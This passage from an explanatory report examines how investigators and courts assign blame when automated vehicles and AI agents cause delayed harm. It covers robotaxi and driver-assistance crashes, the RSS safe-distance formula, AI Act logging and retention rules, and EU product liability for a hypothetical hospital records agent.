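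It is harder to say whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact. The Nissan hit her about two seconds before that point, so the robotaxi should have had more than enough time if it had braked promptly in response. Exponent listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she would enter its lane as a contributing factor.

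Koopman traces the crash further back, to when the pedestrian was crossing the robotaxi's own lane. The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph because it predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. It then tracked her as she stopped in front of the Nissan, but didn't treat this as a warning. Koopman thinks at least some human drivers would have braked.

Exponent compared the robotaxi with a reasonable human driver, who would typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds just to react to someone landing in the lane. That comparison is fair if the standard is ordinary driving, but companies often promote self-driving cars by saying they react faster than people. Outsiders also can't easily check Exponent's reasoning. Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out that the published version is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants.

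### Complacency in cars that people can buy

Vasquez was a trained employee testing experimental software, but complacency has since become a problem among ordinary drivers too. In March 2026, the NTSB (2026) announced its findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road.

In early 2024, Fords using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in the other vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes.

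It also criticised the design. Ford's driver-monitoring system missed some glances away from the road and could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set BlueCruise to travel up to 20 mph above the speed limit. The board made recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation.

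A company could hardly claim that this kind of inattention was unforeseeable. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had already asked six carmakers, not including Ford, to get better at detecting when drivers stop paying attention. But a general warning about distracted drivers does not establish how much a particular driver relied on a particular system, and the NTSB noted that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash.

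### Waymo's school buses

Two open investigations concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. One began after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where state law requires drivers to wait while children get on or off. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025. On 10 December, Waymo told the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

The violations continued, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The school district reported another violation two days later.

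Before blaming the remote worker, who is in a similar position to the nurse in the hospital case, an investigator would want to know what the worker could see, how long they had to answer, and why one wrong reply was enough to make the car leave while the stop arms were still out. If the car often sent this question unnecessarily, the worker was more likely to make a mistake. The NTSB has not published answers to these questions.

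The recall complicates the search for a cause, as the hospital's April update did, because an error in the autumn software may not explain a violation in January. Koopman wants to know whether the problem was new in autumn 2025 or had been there all along. He notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that catch passing cars, so a lack of reports elsewhere isn't good evidence that the cars behaved better there.

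A known fault also raises the question of what the company should do until the fault is fixed. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating when buses were picking up or dropping off children, but Waymo refused. Koopman counts two failed fixes and estimates very roughly that Waymo's record with school buses was ten times worse than human drivers'. Whatever caused the violation on 12 January, Waymo could not claim to be unaware of the risk after the October inquiry and the December recall.

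### When should the clock start?

The other Waymo investigation concerns a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

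Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison starts when the girl came into view, so it doesn't assess whether the car's speed before then was appropriate.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) starts earlier. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day, the nearby children and the double-parked vehicles. A rough calculation shows how much a slightly lower speed could have mattered. The same braking over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts at. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before it hit the child, a reduction of at least 17² − 6²,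 or 253. At 15 mph the squared speed is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. The car may have reacted better than a human would and still have been going too fast for that street.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed both Waymo cases as ongoing when the board updated it in April 2026. Koopman estimates 12 to 24 months, which would put the final reports in 2027 or early 2028.

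### Dating blame to the start of the danger

One formal method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets the starting time in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that proving a car's safety by driving alone might take some thirty billion miles, and that engineers should instead give the car explicit rules for avoiding blame.

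RSS starts with the distance that a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes that the front car may suddenly brake as hard as it can, while the rear car takes some time to respond, may be accelerating until it does, and then brakes less sharply:

safe distance = v(r)ρ + ½aρ² + (v(r) + aρ)² / 2b(min) − v(f)² / 2b(max)

Here v(r) and v(f) are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b(min), and the front car brakes at no more than b(max). If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

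Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s².

1. While responding, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
2. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

A similar rule covers the sideways distance between cars. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. After a crash, an investigator works backwards to the moment, called the *blame time*, when the situation last changed from safe to dangerous. From then on, each driver has to respond in a specified way, for example by braking at a rate of at least b(min) after the response time. Whoever failed to do so is responsible.

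A tailgater's mistake therefore begins when they close the gap to less than 56.5 metres without dropping back, perhaps several minutes before the front car brakes. If another driver instead cuts in too closely from the next lane, the danger starts with that move, and the driver who cut in is responsible even though the car behind hits theirs. If everyone follows the rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times hold, there will provably be no collisions of the kinds the model covers.

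The answer depends heavily on those assumptions. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls from 56.5 to 26.25 metres, and a driver who leaves a two-second gap, or 40 metres, is well within the rules instead of breaking them. Supporters of RSS can reply that any standard of careful driving involves such choices, and that it is better for a regulator to publish the numbers in advance than for experts to argue over them after a crash.

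Road conditions also vary more than the formula allows for. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that slopes, bends and slippery surfaces change how quickly a car can stop, sometimes while it is already braking. Allowing for the worst case can require very large gaps. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, the safe distance in the example rises to about 77 metres. They also found that the original formula can miss collisions that happen partway through braking, and they extended it to cover those cases.

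The car also has to know what is around it. In Tempe, the SUV was travelling at about 20 m/s, so with the same assumptions it would have needed 81.5 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. It was that far from the point of impact about 4.3 seconds before the crash, when Herzberg had not yet reached its lane. The blame time would therefore fall within about the last four seconds. Under RSS, the SUV would probably be responsible for not braking, but investigators could not use the model to trace the failure to the discarded tracking history or to Uber's decision to use one operator. A defender could fairly answer that the model is for assessing driving, and that once the software is found at fault, investigators can ask the company why.

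The distance formula fits the Cruise crash less well. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second after the pedestrian landed in its lane, which is within the one-second response time in the example. By that standard it would not be to blame for hitting her, even though braking immediately would have avoided the impact. A regulator could allow computers less time to respond. But the formula does not cover the dragging, the part of the accident that Exponent thought an alert human would have avoided.

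RSS also requires extra caution where a driver's view is limited, which is relevant to the Santa Monica crash. A car must allow for people who might step out from behind an obstacle, assuming they move no faster than some reasonable speed. Somebody would have to decide whether to expect a child to run into the road outside a school, and how fast the child might run.

To apply the same idea to the hospital, somebody would have to define when a patient's situation becomes dangerous. The blame time is in January if a false allergy entry is dangerous as soon as it is in the record, but in September if the danger starts only when ordinary checks can no longer stop the drug from reaching the patient. The distance between two cars is measurable, but hospitals have no equivalent measure of how close a false record is to harming someone.

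## What records must survive until the harm appears

Investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the Tempe crash because the car had logged them and Uber still had the logs. In the hospital case, nobody has a reason to look for the relevant records until they are eight months old. A company could meet the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs and still have deleted them by then.

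### What a replay needs from the past

To re-run the January agent, an investigator needs to know what it read and did at each step, what its tools returned, which model and software it ran on, and which random numbers decided its choices. Mahale turns this into a specification with twelve requirements and explains what goes wrong without each one:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
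|---|---|
| 1. The run's identifier, the order of its steps, and whose output each step used | Every estimate fails, because each one holds the earlier steps fixed |
| 2. The type of each step, such as a model call or a retrieval | The investigator can't tell which changes are valid at that step |
| 3. Each step's inputs and outputs | There is no original action to replace, and nobody can check a later reconstruction |
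| 4. A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, with no AI model in it | The scoring model's own variation gets mixed into every effect |
| 5. Random numbers that depend only on the run, the step and the repeat | The total effect with original randomness turns into the one with fresh randomness, so an irrelevant step can look decisive |
| 6. The probabilities from which the model drew each choice | Estimates of mediated effects become less precise |
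| 7. The model version, software and hardware | A difference on replay could come from the agent or from the server |
| 8. Which tools are safe to run again | The replay may skip a dangerous step without anyone noticing |
| 9. The outside data each tool read, and when | The replay compares two different worlds |
| 10. All of this, for as long as the technical documentation | The evidence disappears before the dispute starts |
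| 11. A shared identifier, if several companies hold parts of the run | Nobody can put the run back together |
| 12. Effects with their plus or minus signs, and a count of cases with no valid share | A mediated "share" above 100% can pass unnoticed |

The first four items let an investigator put the steps in order, which Mahale thinks most monitoring software already does. Replay also requires the next five. Mahale considers the fifth the most important to adopt early, because it takes no extra effort to include when engineers design the system and they can't add it afterwards.

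No company has yet tried to meet the specification, and the hospital case exposes some gaps in it. The seventh requirement covers the model's name and version, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to keep the model itself, or software that can run it, after the April update.

Mahale's list of step types also has no entry for a human approval. A log that records only "approved" supports the accusation that the nurse didn't check, but omits details that might explain why, such as what was on the screen or how many other entries were waiting.

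Mahale ties each decision to a single run, but the September proposal depended on a database field that another run had filled in that January. The field would have to include that run's identifier. Otherwise an investigator could have complete records of both runs and no way to tell that they were connected.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of the duties relevant here cover "high-risk" systems and fall on *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, or *deployers*, who use one, such as hospitals. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment, or because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

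*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after launch, and oversee its daily operation. A provider could meet all three aims without recording which document led an agent to make a given entry.

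Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. This is the article's only requirement to record a human check, and it wouldn't cover the nurse.

Mahale found that the Commission's request for a technical standard on logging specifies the standard in only 32 words, which tell the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. A draft standard was open for comment until August 2026, and it may be more specific than the law.

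The Act also requires technical documentation, including a description of how the system's components feed into each other. That description would show that the January agent normally reads letters before it fills in forms, but not what it read about this patient.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

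In the hospital case, the six-month retention period for logs starts in January and ends in July. The hospital and the supplier could both delete their logs in August, before the patient receives the penicillin in September. Technical documentation has to be kept for ten years, so, as Mahale points out, the general description of the system must be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did.

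The right to sue also lasts much longer than six months. In the EU, people can generally bring a product liability claim until ten years after the product went on the market. A patient could therefore have years left to sue over a run whose logs were lawfully deleted before the injury.

Six months is only the minimum. Both articles also require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The purpose of an allergy entry is to inform prescriptions for years, perhaps for the rest of the patient's life, so a lawyer could argue that six months was never appropriate for this agent. That seems a good argument, but a hospital would be unwise to assume its supplier has reached the same conclusion on its own.

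### Incidents and explanations

Two other duties look more promising for tracing a harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 if somebody has died. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

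The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the but-for test to decide what counts as a causal link, and it includes indirect harm. One example is an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, which is close to what the false entry did. But the draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users, and the supplier might say that the nurse made one by signing without checking. The hospital could fairly reply that automation complacency made this error predictable.

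The draft lists software updates, changes to log files and the overwriting of training data among the alterations that could spoil an investigation. Restricting these alterations would not have preserved the January model, because the restriction applies to investigations of incidents, and in April nobody knew there was anything to investigate.

It may also protect the system that made the original error. The hospital must tell the provider about a serious incident, and in September the obvious provider to call is the one whose model proposed penicillin. Unless somebody traces the entry back to January, the first agent's supplier may never hear about the injury.

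The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than a critical infrastructure system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

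A manual on the website of Austria's social ministry describes such an explanation as often a prerequisite for claiming compensation. It might not help our patient much. The hospital could truthfully explain that a model proposed penicillin, that the record listed no allergy, and that a clinician agreed. Article 86 doesn't clearly require the hospital to explain why the record was wrong. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to an explanation will probably have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent.

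### Which duties apply now

Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties to log, keep logs and maintain technical documentation now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those covered through Annex I.

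The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 73 and 86. Mahale concludes that both articles have applied since August 2026, so for sixteen months people can demand an explanation of an automated credit decision while the Act requires nobody to keep the records behind it.

This gap exists in the text of the law, but the right may be weaker than Mahale suggests. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle, because it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, that excludes most of the systems people deal with today from both Article 86 and the logging rules.

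Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, doesn't use Mahale's dates either. It lists incident reporting as starting in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for the others. Anyone injured in the meantime should probably not count on either article.

The exemption for older systems could last for years. A supplier that has sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which could matter for a public hospital.

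### Would the hospital's agent be covered at all?

Suppose the hospital case happens in 2031, with systems new enough for the Act to apply. The September model proposes drugs, so it could well count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk. The January agent only fills in records, a task that is not on the Annex III list. Its supplier could describe it as office software, and then none of these logging duties would apply to the system that made the original error.

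The patient could argue that the agent is a safety component, because a component can qualify if its failure endangers people's health, even if its maker intended it only to save time. But the agent would still have to be part of a product that the Act covers, so the argument depends largely on whether the hospital bought it as part of a regulated device or separately.

For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights obligations and leaves physical injuries to medical device law. The right to an explanation in Article 86 wouldn't apply either, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. So even in 2031, the Act's most useful provisions might cover loan applicants but not the patient.

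### What cars have to record

Road vehicles follow different rules. EU law requires new cars to have an event data recorder, and UN Regulation No 160 sets out what it stores, such as speed and braking during the five seconds before a crash. UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a second recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it.

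These recorders can show whether the car or the person was driving, and how the car moved. They would not have shown why Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path in Tempe. Investigators could work that out only with the company's internal logs.

In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing order since 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order covers crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash, and it gives companies five days to report the most serious ones. Companies must report what they know, but the order doesn't require them to build a recorder.

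The AI Act adds little for type-approved vehicles. They belong to a group of products to which only a few of its provisions apply directly, and Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 do not. The Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including logging, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved into the same group, the Commission must also carry over the rules on keeping logs and reporting incidents. A similar instruction for cars would have been sensible.

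A crash recorder can be small because it overwrites old data until there is an impact, then keeps only the last few seconds. This works when the error and the harm are close together in time. But at the hospital, nothing happens in January to show that one allergy entry out of thousands will matter in September.

### Keeping records for longer

Mahale proposes keeping the full record for as long as the technical documentation, which would mean ten years. Most of those records would concern decisions that harmed nobody. A hospital's records would include letters about patients' illnesses, copied into logs that more people might be able to read and hackers could steal. EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete identifiable data once they no longer need it. Mahale acknowledges that keeping logs for ten years raises a data protection question but does not try to answer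 it.

Cost is a weaker objection for most of the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's agents complete 1,000 runs a day and each involves 200 kilobytes of text. Ten years of text would take up about 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The sixth requirement, the model's probabilities, would need far more storage. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens per run and stores two bytes for each of 100,000 possible tokens every time, the total is 2,000 times larger, or about 1,460 terabytes, which few hospitals would pay to store. Mahale expects companies to negotiate this requirement away first, and dropping it makes attribution less precise but not impossible. A supplier that had kept the old model and could run it reproducibly might recalculate the probabilities when needed.

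The privacy problem is also smaller if the parties split the records. The hospital already holds the allergy letter in the patient's file. The supplier could keep the model, the software settings, the random number keys and a *hash* of each document, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. After an injury, the hospital would supply the letter, and the hash would show whether it was the one the agent had read. This arrangement matches Mahale's third requirement, which allows hashes as long as somebody can still retrieve the content. The arrangement fails if either side loses its records, so the contract would have to specify who keeps what.

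A fixed retention period is probably the wrong rule for this kind of error. If the hospital deletes the January log after six months, or even ten years, clinicians may still be relying on the allergy entry. The hospital should keep the log of how the agent made the entry at least as long as the entry remains in use, and then until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

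## EU product liability when defect and damage are years apart

The deadline for suing over a defective product in the EU depends largely on when its maker first put it on the market, so a patient's claim can expire before the product has injured anyone.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules, replacing a 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own laws. Liability remains strict, so under Article 10 an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

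To apply these rules to the hospital case, suppose the records agent first goes on sale in March 2027. It makes the false allergy entry in January 2028, its supplier replaces the model in April 2028, and the penicillin injures the patient in September 2028.

### What counts as a product and as damage

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the articles, software counts whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

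The rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial agent can be liable for the software's defects, even though the volunteers who wrote it are not.

Information is not a product either, but any argument by the supplier that the false entry is only information should fail. The patient's complaint is about the program that wrote the entry, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage when it runs.

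A hospital that buys an agent is only a user, so the patient can't claim against it under these rules. But if the hospital builds its own agent, Article 4 treats it as a manufacturer, as it does anyone who develops a product for their own use. The recitals include products made for publicly funded services.

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. A false entry in a hospital record therefore gives the patient no claim until it leads to an injury. Whether the patient can also recover money for pain and suffering depends on national law. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has no claim under the directive, because financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough.

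### Which directive applies

The new rules apply to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the product in the EU as part of a business. "Putting into service" means first using it there in a business when nobody has placed it on the market before.

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products launched "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products from before that date. A product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap.

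An agent that went on sale in 2025 would normally remain under the 1985 rules even if it injured someone in 2030, because the date of the injury doesn't affect which rules apply. That could decide the case, since it used to be disputed whether software was a product at all (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

An update can change which directive applies. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new rules. The recitals support this for substantial modifications, since a substantially modified product counts as new, but not for routine updates.

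The dates are also harder to establish for software than for kettles. Each kettle has its own first sale, whereas all customers of a cloud service may use the same copy. The directive doesn't specify whether a customer who signs up in 2029 receives a new product or the one the supplier launched in 2027.

### When the defect has to exist

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. According to the recitals, this means the expectations of the public at large rather than those of a particular patient.

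Those expectations can change over time. For an ordinary product, a court applies the expectations that held when it went on the market. If the maker keeps control afterwards, the court applies those that held when that control ended. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply software updates, so the agent's supplier would still have been in control in September 2028.

If every rival agent could read scanned allergy letters reliably by summer 2028, the patient could argue that the public had come to expect this. The supplier would cite Article 7(3), under which a product isn't defective for the sole reason that a better one exists. The word "sole" means the patient's argument could still succeed, but it would need more than a comparison with newer products. Similarly, a correct reading of the letter by the April model doesn't by itself prove that the January model was defective.

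It is also unclear whether one mistake amounts to a defect. An agent might misread one allergy letter in 10,000 and still be more reliable than the clerks it replaced. Its supplier could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The patient could cite the directive's recitals, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide.

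Article 11 gives manufacturers two defences that depend on time. The first is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This makes sense for a kettle that somebody later damaged, but it would let software suppliers avoid liability for their own bad updates. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence when the defect results from any of the following, as long as it was within the manufacturer's control:

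- a connected digital service that the product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one can't use the missing update as a defence. According to the recitals, this rule doesn't apply if the owner received a safety update and didn't install it.

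The second defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a supplier can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence would be weak for an agent that misreads scanned letters, since a supplier could find that problem by testing the agent on them. It is more plausible for a fault that appears only when certain systems are combined and that no existing test could reveal.

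The wording is ambiguous for products that stay under the manufacturer's control. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, so a supplier could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at one of those times. The recitals don't settle the point, since recital 59 repeats both alternatives while recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If the period of control counts, the defence fails once the defect becomes discoverable while the supplier can still fix it. That reading fits the directive better, because Article 11(2) holds suppliers responsible for missing safety updates.

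### Three years to sue, ten years before the claim expires

Article 16 gives an injured person three years to start proceedings, counted from when they know, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company that can be held liable. This suits delayed harm fairly well. The patient knows about the injury in September 2028. If nobody traces it to the records agent until June 2030, and the patient couldn't reasonably have found out sooner, the deadline for suing that agent's supplier would be June 2033. The deadline for suing the second model's supplier could be earlier, because its role was obvious from the start.

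Article 17 sets a separate ten-year expiry period, which runs from the date the product went on the market, whether or not anyone knows about the defect. For the records agent, it ends in March 2037.

Suppose the hospital still uses the same agent in January 2037, and the agent makes the same mistake about another patient. The right to compensation expires in March, and staff give the patient penicillin in September. That patient would have no claim under the directive, even though the error was only eight months old and there was no injury to sue over before the right expired.

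An exception extends the period to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear, but a delay before the error causes any injury doesn't qualify. If an AI system recommended too high a dose of radiation and the patient developed cancer 15 years later, the longer period could apply. An allergic reaction usually appears soon after the drug is taken, so the patient in the hospital case would get only ten years, however long the false entry had gone unnoticed.

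The recitals justify the time limit on the grounds that products age and safety standards improve. That is a good reason to end a manufacturer's liability for a kettle it sold decades ago, but it is less convincing for software that the supplier still operates and can correct at any time. A supplier could object that insurance would be hard to price without a final date, but the time limit could run from when the supplier stopped controlling the product.

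### When an update restarts the ten years

A new expiry period begins when a substantially modified product goes on the market or into service. Under the recitals, if the modification is a software update, the period begins on the date of the modification. They also cover AI systems, which can substantially modify themselves through continuous learning.

Under Article 4(18), any definition of a substantial modification in the relevant product safety law comes first. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

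1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

If the April 2028 update meets this test, the updated agent's expiry period runs until April 2038 instead of March 2037. But a supplier whose original risk assessment planned for a new model every year could argue that it foresaw the change. An update that only makes the agent safer would fail the second condition. Under the recitals, lesser updates leave the original expiry period unchanged, so a supplier could replace most of an agent's code over ten years without restarting the period.

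A restart might not help with a mistake the agent made before the update. The January version, which went on the market in March 2027, wrote the false entry. A patient injured by the entry in late 2037 would have to persuade a court that the modified product caused the damage.

If a contractor substantially modifies the agent by retraining it outside the supplier's control and then supplies it to the hospital, Article 8 makes the contractor liable as a manufacturer. The contractor can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the retraining did not affect, which may be hard with a neural network.

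### Getting evidence and easing the burden of proof

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant through the court. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence clearly. Under the recitals, this evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. A supplier might therefore have to produce a readable account of the January run instead of a folder of raw logs.

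This disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant still has, so it doesn't help with logs that the supplier lawfully deleted after six months. It also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which matters because the hospital may hold the allergy letter and the record of the nurse's sign-off.

Article 10 eases the burden of proof through *rebuttable presumptions*, facts that a court treats as proved unless the other side disproves them:

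| What the court presumes | Condition | Possible use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The supplier still has the January log but withholds it |
| Defect, Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The law requires the agent to keep logs, but it has no means of doing so |
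| Defect, Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Doubtful, because the false entry looked normal |
| Causal link, Article 10(3) | The product is defective, and this kind of damage is typical of the defect | The patient reacts to penicillin after the agent recorded no allergy |
| Defect, causal link or both, Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Nobody can re-run the January model |

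The third presumption is the least useful for errors that stay hidden. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes during normal use, whereas an AI agent that fills in a form neatly but wrongly gives little sign that anything has gone wrong.

The presumption of a causal link should help the patient more. Article 10(3) concerns whether the injury is typical of the defect, and a reaction to penicillin is the injury one would expect when a penicillin allergy is missing from the record. A supplier might argue that false allergy records don't typically cause injuries, because the NHS incident reports suggested that staff catch most of them in time, but Article 10(3) doesn't concern how often the defect leads to an injury.

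Article 10(4) contains the broadest presumption. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or prove that its complexity makes the case difficult to establish. The claimant still has to show that the defect or causal link is likely, but the directive sets no percentage for "likely".

In the earlier invented case, an error raises a patient's chance of injury from 0.3 to 0.5. The probability that the injury would not have happened without the error is between 0.4 and 1. Many national courts demand a high degree of probability, so the patient could easily lose under the usual standard. Under Article 10(4), a court might find the causal link likely and presume it. The supplier could then try to rebut the presumption with a Gumbel-max analysis that puts the probability at 0.4, and the judge would have to decide how much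 weight to give a figure that depends on an untestable assumption.

### When several parties contributed

The supplier of the records agent might be liable for the September injury, and so might the developer of the language model inside it if the fault was in that model. It is less clear whether the supplier of the second model, which proposed penicillin, would be liable. Article 7 requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with a product, and a prescribing system will sometimes receive a false record. The patient could argue that the system should have asked about allergies before proposing penicillin, and its supplier could answer that clinicians also rely on signed records.

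Under Article 12, companies that are liable for the same damage can be *jointly and severally* liable, so the patient can recover the full amount from any one of them without first dividing the blame. If the patient's losses are €90,000 and two of three liable companies are bankrupt, the third owes the full €90,000.

The company that pays can seek contributions from the others under Article 14, but national law determines how much. The directive contains no formula, so the company's lawyers might offer the court a Shapley value or a set of responsibility shares. A manufacturer can't seek a contribution from a small software company whose component it used if the manufacturer agreed in advance to waive that right. Such agreements don't affect the patient, because Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to injured people.

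Many AI developers are based outside the EU. In that case, Article 8 lets the patient also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative. If the patient can't identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient, but the patient's own fault can reduce or remove it. A patient who told the nurse "no allergies" might therefore lose some compensation. But the supplier would have to show that the patient was at fault, and a confused or frightened patient may not have been negligent.

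Article 13 applies only if the defect was a cause of the damage, and the directive doesn't define causation. Suppose the GP surgery also sent a false report that would have led to the same injury by itself. Under a strict but-for test, the supplier could argue that its error made no difference. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how national courts treat harm with more than one sufficient cause.

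### The hospital case in three versions

**The defect was in the original model.** Suppose the agent misread scanned letters from the day it went on sale. The supplier can't argue that the defect arose later, and it would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. Its better arguments are that a rare mistake isn't a defect, or that something else altered the entry. The log of the January run, if it still exists, would help to settle whether something else altered the entry.

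The patient might also criticise the supplier for replacing the model in April without rechecking the entries that the old one had written. If the supplier knew by then that the old model misread letters, the patient could argue that a recheck was an update "necessary to maintain safety". The directive doesn't settle whether that phrase covers repairing old data as well as the program.

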